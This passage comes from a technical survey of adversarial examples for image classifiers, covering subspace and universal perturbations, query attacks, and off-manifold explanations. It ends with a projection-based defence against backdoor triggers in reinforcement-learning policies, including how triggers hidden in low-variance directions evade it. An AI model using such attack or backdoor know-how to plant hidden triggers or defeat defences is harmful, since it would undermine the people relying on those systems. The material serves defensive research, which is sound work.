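If V is orthogonal to the gradient at x, the middle term is zero for every δ in V, so the attacker can change f only through the remainder. The remainder is at most L‖δ‖₂²/2 in size, where L bounds how fast the gradient changes. For a small budget ε, this is much smaller than ε‖∇f(x)‖, which is roughly what an unrestricted attacker gains.

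At larger budgets, however, the remainder can be enough for an attack to succeed. Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂² at the point (1, 0), where the gradient is (1, 0). An attacker who can change only x₂ has no first-order effect on the score, but changing x₂ by t gives a score of 1 − t², so she reaches the boundary at t = 1. The shortest unrestricted attack is only slightly shorter, with length 0.87. If the score is x₁ + x₂² instead, the gradient at (1, 0) is the same, but every change to x₂ raises the score, so she never reaches the boundary. So if the gradient has no component in some subspace, a defender can rule out small attacks there, but has to know the curvature to rule out large ones.

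For a uniformly random V of dimension k, α is typically √(k/D), because the gradient direction has squared length 1 and V contains k/D of that on average. Dohmatob and colleagues show that V is viable with α = √(k/D) − t and ρ = 2exp(−t²D/2), for any t between 0 and √(k/D). When D is large, ρ can be small even when t is small. With 10% of the ImageNet dimensions and t = 0.01, V contains at least 0.306 of the gradient's length for about 99.9% of inputs. The attacker has to travel 1/α times as far, which again gives a factor of about 3.2.

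An attacker who has seen some of the model's gradients can choose a better subspace. She averages the matrices g(x)g(x)ᵀ over many inputs and lets V be the span of the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Because g has length 1, all the eigenvalues sum to 1, and the sum of the largest k, written s_k, is the average squared length of the gradient's projection onto V. This squared length is at most 1 for every input, so if the average is close to 1, few inputs can be far below it. For any α below √s_k, this V is viable with ρ = (1 − s_k)/(1 − α²). If s_k = 0.9, for example, at least about 87% of inputs have half or more of their gradient's length in V. A random subspace would need a quarter of all the dimensions to contain half of the gradient's length.

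The smallest k that works depends on the model. For a linear classifier, all the gradients point the same way, so k = 1 is enough. Dohmatob and colleagues computed 1,000 gradients for each of several networks, and the largest eigenvalue was well above the others each time. They then used the first eigenvector as a universal perturbation, which is the case k = 1, and the fooling rate rose quickly with the budget.

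This gradient matrix describes the directions to which the model responds and is different from the covariance matrix Σ that defines the safe subspace. As the linear classifiers A and B showed, the directions to which a model responds can lie inside E or almost entirely in E⊥.

### The margin

Viability measures how well V lines up with the gradient, but the attacker also has to cover the distance to the boundary. Dohmatob and colleagues define the margin of an input on the side under attack as

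m(x) = f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖₂.

The distance m(x) to the decision boundary is exact for a linear classifier and a first-order estimate for other classifiers. If V contains a fraction α of the gradient's length, an attacker of a linear classifier must move x a distance of m(x)/α within V to reach the boundary. The fooling rate is then the share of inputs with m(x) ≤ αε.

For a curved boundary, suppose that she moves a distance s along the gradient's projection onto V. Her gain is at least s‖Proj_V(∇f(x))‖ − Ls²/2. As long as s is no more than ‖Proj_V(∇f(x))‖/L, the second term cancels at most half of the first. This accounts for the factor of 2 in the general bound,

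E[FR(V; ε)] ≥ P(m(X) ≤ αε/2) − ρ − γ, for ε ≤ αβ/L,

where the average is over V if V is random, and the gradient has length at least β for all but a share γ of inputs. The limit on ε keeps the attacker in the region where the gradient at her starting point is still a good guide.

If f is convex and V never contains more than a fraction α′ of the gradient's length, FR(V; ε) also has an upper bound, P(m(X) ≤ α′ε). Convexity makes the remainder positive, as in the example with x₁ + x₂², so curvature can only hinder the attacker.

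Dohmatob and colleagues tested the lower bound by running attacks in random subspaces on two-layer networks with simulated data and on a convolutional network that distinguishes the digits 0 and 8. The measured fooling rates were above the bound in every case, as the theory predicts. Because these are small models with two classes, the experiments don't show how tight the bound would be for a large ImageNet classifier.

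The margin also explains why so few dimensions can be enough. If each entry of an input has size about 1, the input has length about √D. Others have proved that for networks with random weights, the margin stays around 1 as D grows, and experiments suggest the same for trained networks. With D = 150,528, an input has length about 388. An attacker limited to 388 random directions, about 0.26% of the total, needs a budget of around 20, or about a twentieth of the input's length.

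### Low frequencies and limited queries

Attackers who can only send queries have a practical reason to use few directions, since they have to estimate the gradient one query at a time. In *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019) consider a model that returns only its top label. Their attack, qFool, adds random noise to an image until the label changes, then moves back to the decision boundary. From there it tries many small random steps and averages them, after reversing the sign of those that do not cross the boundary. The components parallel to the boundary tend to cancel, which leaves an estimate of the direction perpendicular to it. The attacker then searches along that direction from the original image.

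In the subspace version, the random steps contain only low frequencies, which are patterns that vary slowly across an image. For images of 224 × 224 pixels, Liu and colleagues kept 75 × 75 frequencies, about 11% of the dimensions. With roughly 10,000 queries per image on three ImageNet networks, this version found perturbations 15% to 37% shorter than the full-space version did. By the √(D/k) rule, a random subspace of that size would make the shortest perturbation about three times as long as in the full space.

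The comparison mainly reflects the limited number of queries, although low frequencies probably also hold more than their share of the gradient. In the full space, 10,000 queries give a poor estimate of the gradient, and restricting the search improves it. On VGG-19, one of the three networks, qFool's perturbations in the subspace were nearly five times as long as those found by DeepFool, an attack that can read the gradients directly. So the experiment is good evidence that a low-frequency subspace is sufficient, but it does not show that the shortest attacks lie there. Liu and colleagues also found that the best subspace size was between 70 × 70 and 90 × 90. With fewer frequencies the perturbations grew longer, presumably because the subspace misses too much of the gradient.

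Dohmatob and colleagues cite another query attack, SimBA, that used an even smaller subspace. It succeeded on more than 98.6% of ImageNet attempts while changing as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates, about 1.1% of the total.

However, a small set of useful directions need not form a subspace. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) compares two ways of learning where a query attack should search. Restricting the search to a linear subspace of 9,024 principal components worked about as well as leaving it unrestricted. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns a compressed description and can represent curved sets, did much better.

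### Larger images

The experiments so far kept the model fixed and restricted the directions available to the attacker. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) instead varied the input size in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*. They took photographs of vegetable seeds and food, and pictures from ten image generators, and shrank each to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They trained 192 networks, each at a single size, covering four architectures with and without defences. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per entry that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

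From the smallest images to the largest, that figure for the most robust network at each size fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the generated pictures. Attacks therefore became much easier per pixel. But the number of entries rose 39-fold, so the total l2 length of the perturbation still grew, by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.6 depending on the dataset. Whether larger images are easier to attack depends on which measure is used, and the per-pixel measure is probably closer to what a viewer notices.

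Forcing a particular wrong label required surprisingly little extra change to the image. Averaged over the target labels, the mean squared change was 2.2 to 3.9 times that of an attack that accepts any wrong label, so the perturbation was roughly 1.5 to 2 times as long.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images, or the architecture of neural networks. The geometric explanation relies on concentration of measure, which means that in a high-dimensional cube, almost every point is close to any given region that fills a fair part of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues used this in 2019 to prove that every classifier has adversarial examples for nearly all inputs, provided that no class is concentrated in a tiny volume.

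Real images seem to violate that condition. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted the tightest box they could around each class, aligned with its principal components, and found that its volume shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixels grows. For the seed images at 32 pixels a side, the measured rate is so high that the theorem only guarantees attacks that change a typical pixel by about half its range, so it does not explain imperceptible attacks. The boxes are rough because the researchers had to create most of the images by flipping, rotating and filtering a few hundred originals per class, but the gap is too large for a moderate error in the volumes to change this conclusion.

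There is also a simple argument that extra pixels alone do not make a classifier weaker. Suppose a model shrinks each large image by averaging blocks of pixels, then applies a classifier for small images. To fool it, an attacker has to change the block averages as much as she would have to change the small image, so the mean squared change per pixel cannot be smaller than it would be for the small image. The trained networks did worse than this, presumably because they had learned to use fine detail, which also made them more accurate on clean images.

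The results for one of the four architectures suggest the same thing. It resizes every image to 224 × 224 before classifying it, yet attacks on it still became easier as the original images grew. The network's input size after resizing was constant, so it can't explain the change, but the finer detail in the images might.

Godfrey and colleagues favour a different explanation, that networks behave almost linearly around each input and a linear score adds up many small changes. Their scaling law fits this well. They also infer from the proof by Shafahi and colleagues that, at a fixed l2 or l∞ budget, success should not depend on k, which does not obviously agree with their data. They do not call it refuted, because the proof contains only inequalities. But their experiments held each network fixed and varied only the attacker's access, so the results can explain why losing directions weakens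 the attack as much as it does, but not why training on larger images produces networks that fail under smaller changes per pixel.

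## Do attacks on image classifiers share a subspace?

An attacker's shortest attacks may cluster in a few directions even when she is free to use all of them. This is the containing subspace claim, and the evidence for it depends on whether each image x has its own subspace V_x or all images share one V. The two versions coincide for a linear classifier, but *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) notes that a complicated decision boundary can break this pattern. A deep network is roughly linear near each image, with a gradient that changes from image to image, so a small V_x is almost guaranteed, but finding a small V shared by all images would be a real discovery.

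### One vector for most images

The best-known evidence for a shared subspace comes from 2016 work on universal perturbations, which tested the ImageNet networks of that time. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built each universal perturbation v by going through 10,000 training images one at a time. Whenever v failed to fool an image, they computed the smallest additional perturbation that would move the image across the decision boundary, added it to v, and reduced v if it exceeded the maximum allowed norm. On 50,000 new images, the resulting vectors changed between 78% and 94% of the predicted labels, depending on the network and the norm. For one network, a vector built from only 500 training images, half the number of classes, fooled more than 30% of new images.

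The vectors also worked on other networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a vector made for VGG-19 fooled each of five other networks on at least 53% of images.

To explain this, they computed the shortest attack on each of many images for the network CaffeNet and scaled it to length 1. The shortest route to a surface meets it at a right angle, so these vectors are normals to the decision boundary. They then computed the singular values of a matrix with these normals as its columns. The singular values show how much of the columns' combined length falls along each of a set of orthogonal directions. A linear classifier with two classes would give one nonzero singular value, while random columns give values that decline slowly. CaffeNet's values declined quickly, so the normals for different images tend to point along some of the same directions.

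They tested this by drawing a random vector from the span of the top 100 singular directions and adding it to images they had not used to find those directions. With an l2 length of 2,000 in each case, the fooling rates were

- 10% for a random direction in the whole input space,
- nearly 38% for the random vector from the 100-dimensional span,
- 85% for the optimised universal perturbation.

The 100 directions are clearly special, but the experiment is better evidence that they are sufficient for fooling the classifier than that they contain the shortest attacks. By the paper's numbers, the shortest attack on a typical image has a length of about 50, so a universal perturbation is about 40 times as long. If the boundary is flat, a universal perturbation needs only 1/40 of its length along the normal to cross it. It can therefore be more than 88 degrees away from the shortest attack on every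 image it fools.

The same arithmetic gives a rough way to interpret the 38%. A random vector in the span points away from a given flat boundary half the time, so it could fool at most about half the images even if the span contained every normal. With a typical distance of 50, the expected rate is about 40% if the span contains all of each normal, and about 31% if it contains half of each normal's length. The calculation is too rough to distinguish these two cases, because it treats all images as equally far from the boundary and wrongly predicts a rate near zero for random directions in the full space.

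Universal perturbations are also far from unique. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five for the same network by shuffling the training images, and no two had a normalised inner product above 0.1. Random vectors would typically have inner products of around 0.1 in a 100-dimensional subspace and around 0.003 in the whole input space. The result is compatible with a shared subspace of 100 dimensions, but not with one of two or three.

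After a network was fine-tuned on images carrying any of ten universal perturbations, a new perturbation computed for the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7% before retraining. Repeating the process once more left the rate at 80.0%.

### Counting directions at one image

The 2017 work by Tramèr and colleagues is also historical, and it concerns a single input at a time. They looked for as many mutually orthogonal perturbations of one image as possible, each of which had to raise the model's loss J, a measure of its error, by at least γ within an l2 budget of ε. To first order, a perturbation r raises the loss by r·∇J. At full length, r therefore has to have an overlap of at least

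α = γ / (ε‖∇J‖₂)

with the gradient direction, where the overlap is the dot product of the two directions scaled to length 1. The squares of the overlaps between one direction and several mutually orthogonal ones add up to at most 1, so kα² ≤ 1 for k perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues prove that this limit is attainable, which gives

k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, D).

In four dimensions, for example, the gradient direction (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 has an overlap of 1/2 with each of the four coordinate axes. If α = 1/2, all four axes qualify, and no fifth direction is orthogonal to all of them.

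The researchers usually did not know how large γ had to be for the label to change, so they tried several values and kept the set with the most successful perturbations. With a budget of 5 on MNIST, they found an average of 44.28 orthogonal directions per image for a fully connected network, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. On average, 24.87 of these directions also fooled a second, deeper network. For a pair of convolutional networks, they found an average of 15.18 directions, of which 2.24 also fooled the second network.

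These counts do not measure the dimension of a subspace that contains the shortest attacks. For a linear classifier, the shortest attacks on all images lie on one line, but the formula gives k = ⌊(ε/m)²⌋ for an image at distance m from the boundary, which is 25 when m = 1 and ε = 5. Doubling the budget ε raises the count to 100 for the same model. The count depends mainly on how large the budget is relative to the distance to the boundary, so the convolutional networks' lower counts may only mean that their boundaries were further away.

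The word "subspace" also slightly overstates the finding. Tramèr and colleagues report that random perturbations of length 5 in the span of the directions fooled the first fully connected network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. If the boundary is flat, reversing a successful perturbation moves the image away from it, so at most half of a subspace could work. But sums of the directions with nonnegative weights always work, and they fill a cone around the gradient. The high rates suggest that the samples came from such a cone, or that the boundary was far from flat at that distance.

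The method uses only the gradient at the clean image, which is unreliable far from that image, and a perturbation budget of 5 is more than half the norm of a typical MNIST digit. It also doesn't show whether the cones for different images share any directions.

### Seven directions read from the network

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, use much smaller budgets and compute a V_x for each image from the network's weights. Their method relies on a property of the ReLU, the common network unit that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Let z be the list of numbers entering one layer of ReLUs, and let v be its negative part, scaled to length 1. Removing from z its component along v gives the layer's output:

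ReLU(z) = (I − vvᵀ)z.

For example, if z = (5, −3, −4), then v = (0, −0.6, −0.8), v·z = 5, and z − 5v = (5, 0, 0), which equals ReLU(z). The formula is exact for this z but approximate for a nearby z with the same v, because a real ReLU layer zeroes each negative entry separately.

If we replace every ReLU layer in this way and multiply out, the network becomes a fixed affine map plus a correction that depends on the image. The correction depends on at most one input direction per ReLU layer, which for layer ℓ is W₁ᵀW₂ᵀ…W_ℓᵀv_ℓ, where the W are the weight matrices. Johnson and Rim's network for MNIST has three ReLU layers and two max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small block. Each max-pooling layer can be rewritten exactly as two ReLU layers, so there are at most seven directions in the 784-dimensional input space. These directions change with the image because each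 v does.

The main test used AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, with perturbations limited to a tenth of each image's l2 norm. It succeeded on 28.01% of the test images. Johnson and Rim then removed the component of each perturbation that lay in the seven-dimensional subspace for that image, and the success rate fell to 9.20%. When they instead removed the component in a random seven-dimensional subspace, the median success rate over five trials was 25.42% (range 25.34% to 25.45%).

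The remaining 9.20% is about a third of the original successes. In these cases, the part of the perturbation in the other 777 dimensions was enough to change the label, so the seven directions do not contain every attack, even at the image they were computed for.

A failure after projection also doesn't mean that the whole attack lay in the seven directions, since a perturbation that only just crosses the boundary can fail after losing a small part of its length. In Johnson and Rim's results, cutting the budget by a quarter reduced the success rate to 11.08%, and halving it reduced the rate to about 4%. By this comparison, removing the subspace weakened the attack about as much as a 30% cut in the budget. On a flat boundary, that would mean the seven directions held roughly 30% of the perturbation's squared length, compared with 0.9% for seven random directions. That is a high concentration,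 but most of the squared length would still lie outside the subspace.

The experiment also doesn't test an attacker who adapts, because the perturbations were projected but not optimised again. An attacker who knew which directions were removed could put her whole perturbation budget into the others. By the same flat-boundary estimate, she would move the input about 84% as far toward the boundary as in the original attack, for a success rate of perhaps 15%.

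Two further results suggest that the seven directions explain only part of the network's vulnerability. Moving images along single directions, with steps of up to three times the budget, fooled the network on 7.79% of images, compared with 1.88% for random vectors. Johnson and Rim also trained a network with a penalty on its response to these corrections. For budgets up to 1.2% of the image's length, it was as robust as a network trained on images attacked with a 40-step search. At 10%, attacks succeeded on 11.06% of images against the penalised network and 5.77% against the other. They attribute the gap to larger perturbations switching many units on or off, which the expansion at the clean image does not describe. They do not claim that these results extend beyond MNIST.

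A defender could not copy the projection step, because Johnson and Rim knew δ and subtracted a component from it, whereas a defender sees only x + δ. The defender would also have to remove the image's own components along those directions, to which the network responds strongly.

### Low rank within a single perturbation

*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* makes the broader claim that adversarial perturbations are inherently low-rank, and supports it with a proof and measurements on large image classifiers. The proof starts from the Jacobian, the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the C class scores. To first order, the shortest attack runs along the difference between the rival class's row and the true class's row. More generally, each step of a gradient attack is a weighted sum of the C rows at the current point.

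This confines each step to at most 1,000 of ImageNet's 150,528 dimensions. But the Jacobian's rows change as the attack changes the image, so ten steps could together use up to 10,000 dimensions, and a different image has a different Jacobian. The proof therefore supports a small V_x for short attacks and does not address a shared V.

The measurements concern another kind of rank, that of each colour channel of an image treated as a 224 × 224 matrix. The researchers recorded how much an attack changed the singular values of these matrices, averaged over channels for 1,000 images. About 70% of the relative changes were close to zero on ImageNet, and about 80% on a dataset of bird photographs. In a separate test, the researchers rebuilt perturbations from just the top 20% of each perturbation's singular values. The median perturbation length needed for a successful attack rose only from 2.27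 to 2.44.

The low rank here appears to describe each perturbation separately. A low-rank perturbation is simple when viewed as a grid, for instance because it consists of a few broad stripes, but the perturbations for different images need not be related. For example, a grid with a single bright pixel has rank 1, yet the 50,176 such grids, one for each pixel position, together span every possible pattern in the channel. To measure the dimension of the whole set of perturbations, one would flatten each into a vector and compute the singular values of the matrix of these vectors, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did with their normals.

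The paper's query attacks come closer to testing for shared directions. A linear subspace learned from another network's gradients gave no clear advantage over an unrestricted search, but an autoencoder did. The autoencoder also helped when it was trained on different kinds of images from those being attacked. Against a bird classifier, the unrestricted attack needed a median length of 1.81, compared with about 0.6 using an autoencoder trained on gradients from general photographs and about 0.76 using one trained on gradients from pictures of faces. Attacks on different images and networks evidently have something in common, though it may be little more than a tendency toward certain textures. The failure of the linear version suggests that a flat subspace describes it badly.

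### Attacks that leave the data

Another explanation, the off-manifold account, is that attacks work because they move into the normal space, where the network has seen no training data. It builds on the pattern mentioned earlier, that attacks on data near a curved surface, or manifold, tend to lie in that space. *DRIFT* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, applies the same geometry to photographs. Small changes that keep an image natural run mostly along the surface, while edits such as pixelation mostly leave it. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) bases an attack on the same idea, with a step that pushes the perturbed image back towards the surface to suppress "non-robust orthogonal directions".

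*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that the natural images of one CIFAR-10 class lie on a surface with about 20 dimensions, in a pixel space with 3,072. If so, about 3,050 dimensions are perpendicular to the surface, and a random vector would have more than 99% of its length in them. Finding that attacks mostly point off the surface is therefore weak evidence unless they do so more than random noise does.

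The normal space also changes from point to point on the surface. In the earlier example, where the clean data lie on a circle, the radial direction is different at every point, while the direction perpendicular to the circle's plane is the same everywhere. If the surface is connected, the directions that are normal at every point are exactly those along which the clean data do not vary. These directions make up E⊥ in its strictest form, which can be much smaller than the normal space at any one image.

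*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) offers a reason networks would come to depend on directions with little variance, using the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most of them, but the ranges overlap, so a classifier also needs some feature that varies less. Gradient descent learns the weight on a low-variance feature slowly. When training stops, the boundary may still be closer to the data than necessary, and a small change in the low-variance feature is enough to cross it.

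Salvatore and colleagues present their own results as an explanation of why attacks are so easy. For each class, they started from images of random noise and changed them until a network assigned the class a probability above 90%. They then measured the effective dimension of the resulting set from the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix:

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

This measure equals 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and D if it is spread evenly. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class. For an ImageNet network, it was more than 130,000 out of 150,528. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions were more robust.

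These results rule out the possibility that the images a network mistakes for cats all lie in a small subspace, but they do not show that the shortest attacks need many dimensions. For example, a linear classifier assigns half of the input space to each class, so its class regions have full dimension, yet its shortest attacks all lie on one line. The high figures are also partly due to the sampling. Each sample starts from independent noise, which already varies evenly in every direction, and keeps most of that noise if a small change is enough to make the network confident.

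### Attack directions and accuracy

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, argue that the directions attacks use are also useful for classification, so a defender could not discard them without losing accuracy. For each class, they measured how sharply the decision boundary curves in each direction, on average over many images. Moving an image along one of the most curved directions raised or lowered the score of that class almost regardless of what the image showed. For example, adding a faint diamond pattern to an image of a deer changed its classification to frog. Moving an image along the flattest directions had almost no effect.

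They then projected clean images onto a few directions at a time. In many cases a few highly curved directions per class gave most of the network's accuracy, while the flattest directions were nearly useless. The more accuracy a subspace gave, the larger the share of an attack's length that lay in it. This was true of the shortest attacks found by DeepFool, of single gradient steps and of universal perturbations. When they confined DeepFool to a subspace, it needed short perturbations if people could recognise the projected images and long ones if people could not.

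Jetley and colleagues concluded that suppressing the directions of attack must reduce accuracy. To test this, they shrank 2,000 ImageNet photographs, enlarged them to the original 227 pixels a side, and gave them to AlexNet, an early deep network. They also computed DeepFool perturbations without the resizing, then resized them in the same way, at their original length and at multiples of it.

| Side after shrinking (pixels) | Accuracy on clean images | Fooling rate, original length | Fooling rate, 3× length | Fooling rate, 10× length |
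|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no shrinking) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 88.95% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 77.90% | 95.65% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 59.95% | 88.30% |

The defence appears effective against perturbations of the original length, with a small loss of accuracy. But DeepFool stops just past the boundary, so removing almost any part of its perturbation can undo it. At ten times the length, the perturbations worked again on most images, although the part that survived shrinking to 100 pixels was only about 1.5% as long as the image. An attacker who accounts for the resizing does not need this extra length. Jetley and colleagues found that DeepFool was as effective as before when they restricted its search to directions that survive resizing.

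However, the argument from accuracy depends on how a defender removes the attack directions. Classifier B from the earlier example has weights (1, 0, 10), and its shortest attacks run along that vector. If a defender removes that direction from every input, all scores become zero and the classifier is useless. But if she removes only the third coordinate, which never varies among clean inputs, their scores stay the same and the shortest attack on (3, 1, 0) grows from 0.3 to 3. So a network can rely on the directions that attacks use and still lose no accuracy when a defender projects its inputs onto a suitable E.

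Shrinking images is closer to this second kind of removal, since it discards fine detail, which varies little in photographs. At 100 pixels a side, the photographs kept 97% of their length but AlexNet still lost nearly ten points of accuracy, so the discarded directions were useful to it despite their low variance. A network trained on the smaller images might recover part of the loss, but Jetley and colleagues tested only a fixed network. Johnson and Rim's more robust networks lost essentially no accuracy on clean digits, but they acknowledge that MNIST is so easy that a loss might not show.

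### Which observations each account explains

Universal perturbations are easiest to explain if the boundary normals for different images share a component, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed. According to Jetley and colleagues, they share one because the network uses the amount of certain patterns as evidence for a class, whatever else is in the image. Leaving the data surface does not by itself explain why one vector works on most images, because the directions normal to the surface differ from image to image. It would explain this if the vector lay in the part of the normal space that all images share, and projecting onto E would then remove the vector. None of these experiments measured the E⊥ energy fraction of a universal perturbation.

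The off-manifold account fits another AlexNet result better. Shrinking to 100 pixels preserved 97% of the photographs' length but only 59% of the DeepFool perturbations' length. If we treat the resizing as a projection, which is only roughly true, the discarded part was about 0.8 times as long as the full perturbation. Attacks therefore favour directions in which photographs vary little. Neither shared normals nor the link with accuracy would predict this.

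The loss of accuracy rules out the simplest off-manifold account, in which the low-variance directions are redundant and the network uses them by mistake. It fits the bird-and-insect version, in which the network needs those directions because the classes overlap in the others. That version is compatible with Jetley and colleagues' findings, since a direction can have little variance and still help to tell classes apart. Together, this version and their findings also explain why the enlarged perturbations worked. Much of a small perturbation is fine detail that projection can remove, but the rest lies in directions the classifier needs, and a slightly larger one can succeed using those directions alone.

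## The safe-subspace defence and what it proves

Projecting inputs onto the safe subspace E deletes every trigger in E⊥, but it also slightly changes the clean inputs, and the policy was not trained on the changed versions. Bharti and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much reward a user can lose as a result. They assume that the user cannot retrain the downloaded policy π† but can run it in a trusted environment without triggers.

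She doesn't need to know anything about the trigger or see the policy's parameters, because the defence changes only what the policy receives. Most earlier defences were built for classifiers and require the original training data, retraining, or changes to the network. The most similar one, from 2017, passes a classifier's inputs through an autoencoder, and Bharti and colleagues point out that projection is a special case of this. Their guarantee covers only a single agent. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives this restriction as one reason for developing a defence that also works for teams and opponents.

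### The algorithm

The safe subspace depends on which states count as typical. Bharti and colleagues use the discounted occupancy distribution, which gives a state the probability

d(s) = (1 − γ)[P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + …].

To sample from this distribution, the user runs an episode and keeps the state at a random step t, chosen with probability (1 − γ)γ^t. Earlier steps get more weight, and with γ = 0.99 the first 69 steps have half of the total. This weighting suits the purpose because a policy's value discounts later rewards in the same way.

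The defence then has four steps:

1. Run π† for n clean episodes and keep one state from each, s₁, …, s_n.
2. Compute the estimated covariance matrix Σ_n = (s₁s₁ᵀ + … + s_ns_nᵀ)/n and its eigenvectors.
3. Keep the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Their span, E_n, is the estimate of E.
4. After deployment, project every observation onto E_n, give the result to π†, and take the action it returns.

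Computing the eigenvectors takes on the order of D³ operations, but the user does this only once. Each later step takes about D² operations.

The formula for Σ_n does not subtract the average state. Bharti and colleagues assume that clean states average zero to simplify the analysis, and remark that the method extends directly to other cases. In practice the subtraction matters. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 in every clean image. After subtraction it has no variance, so projection removes any change to it. Without subtraction the pixel contributes to every term of Σ_n, so at least one retained direction is nonzero at that pixel, and part of a trigger there survives projection.

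### The premises

The attacker starts from an optimal policy π* and builds a policy π† that matches it in every state that can occur in clean play but can do almost anything elsewhere. If the published policy is good but not optimal, the same proof bounds the loss relative to that policy's own clean performance.

Clean states must satisfy two conditions. First, their component in E⊥ must never exceed some fixed length C₀, which leaves the attacker room beyond that length to hide the backdoor. C₀ does not appear in the final guarantee. Second, their distribution must be sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values along any direction are about as rare as for a normal distribution. A constant K sets how common these values can be. If Y is the component of a clean state along any direction, with standard deviation σ, the average of exp(Y²/(K²σ²)) must be at most 2.

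All bounded data satisfy this for some K, but K can be large. For normally distributed data, K⁴ is about 7. For a coordinate that is zero except in one state in 10,000, when it is 1 or −1 with equal probability, K⁴ is at least 1.18 million. The number of clean samples the guarantee requires is proportional to K⁴, so rare events in ordinary play make that number much larger.

The policy must be L-Lipschitz. For any two inputs s and s′,

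‖π†(s) − π†(s′)‖₁ ≤ L‖s − s′‖₂.

The left side adds up the absolute differences between the two lists of action probabilities. It is 0 if the lists are the same and 2 if the policy is certain to take one action at s and a different one at s′. The constant L therefore limits how fast the action probabilities can change as the input changes.

Bharti and colleagues consider this reasonable for neural networks trained by gradient descent, and it is if the network outputs probabilities and the agent samples its action from them. But a controller that always takes its top-scoring action has no finite L, because an arbitrarily small step across the border between two actions changes the left side from 0 to 2. Uddin and colleagues invoke the same guarantee for a deep Q-network, which normally takes its top-scoring action.

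Finally, the trigger f must satisfy the subspace trigger assumption. Under any policy, the average length of what the agent perceives, ‖s_t + f‖, must also be at most B at each step. This bound allows occasional large triggers. For example, a trigger of length 1,000 that appears with probability 1% at each step raises the average by no more than 10.

*Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* uses these premises to design an attack in which several malicious agents each place their share of the trigger in a separate part of E⊥. A defender can check some of the premises against clean data, but not the one about where triggers lie. Bharti and colleagues list both that premise and the need for a clean environment as limitations of the defence.

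### Deriving the guarantee

Let π_E be the policy that projects onto the true safe subspace and then applies π†, and let π_n be the one that projects onto the estimate E_n. We write V for the value without triggers and V_f for the value when the attacker uses the trigger function f. Since π† is optimal in clean play, V* = V(π†), and the total loss splits into three parts:

V* − V_f(π_n) = [V(π†) − V(π_E)] + [V(π_E) − V_f(π_E)] + [V_f(π_E) − V_f(π_n)].

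The brackets contain the error caused by discarding clean detail, the effect of the trigger under exact projection, and the error caused by estimating E from samples.

The middle bracket is zero because exact projection deletes a trigger in E⊥. The policy's action probabilities and value are therefore the same as they would be without the trigger.

For the cost of discarding detail, let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted total from taking action a in state s and following π_E afterwards. With rewards between 0 and 1, it lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). A standard result, the performance difference lemma, states that

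V(π†) − V(π_E) = (1/(1 − γ)) · E[ Σ_a (π†(a|s) − π_E(a|s)) Q(s, a) ],

where s is drawn from the occupancy distribution. Three inequalities turn this into a bound:

- The sum over actions is at most ‖π†(s) − π_E(s)‖₁/(1 − γ), because no Q exceeds 1/(1 − γ).
- By the Lipschitz premise, ‖π†(s) − π_E(s)‖₁ is at most L times the distance from s to its projection, which is the length of the discarded part of s.
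- The average of that length is at most the square root of its average square, and the average square is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues.

If v = λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D is the discarded variance, then

V(π†) − V(π_E) ≤ L√v/(1 − γ)².

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) accounts for the steps at which the projected policy can go wrong, and the other bounds the loss from a single error. The bound can be halved without extra assumptions, because both lists of probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting the same number from every Q therefore leaves the sum unchanged, and subtracting the midpoint of the range halves the largest absolute value Q can take.

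An example shows that the squared horizon is not just an artefact of the proof. Suppose a controller earns 1 per step until its first wrong move and nothing afterwards. One coordinate of its clean input is 0.1 or −0.1, equally often, and the defender discards it because the other coordinates vary more. Then √v = 0.1. The attacker trains π† to act correctly at both values but to make the wrong move with probability 0.001 when the coordinate is 0. This requires only L = 0.02.

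No clean state has a 0 in that position, so testing the original policy reveals nothing wrong. But projection puts a 0 there in every state. With γ = 0.99, the value falls by 9.1, from 100 to 90.9, even without a trigger. The bound allows a loss of 20 and the halved version allows 10, so the halved bound can be tightened only slightly. If L were 20, the attacker could make the policy fail at every projected state, so the defence itself would set off the backdoor.

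### The cost of estimating the subspace

The user doesn't know E, and projecting onto an estimate E_n that is slightly tilted lets part of the trigger through. For example, if E_n is off by one degree in the direction of the trigger, a part of length about 4.5 survives the projection of a trigger of length 255.

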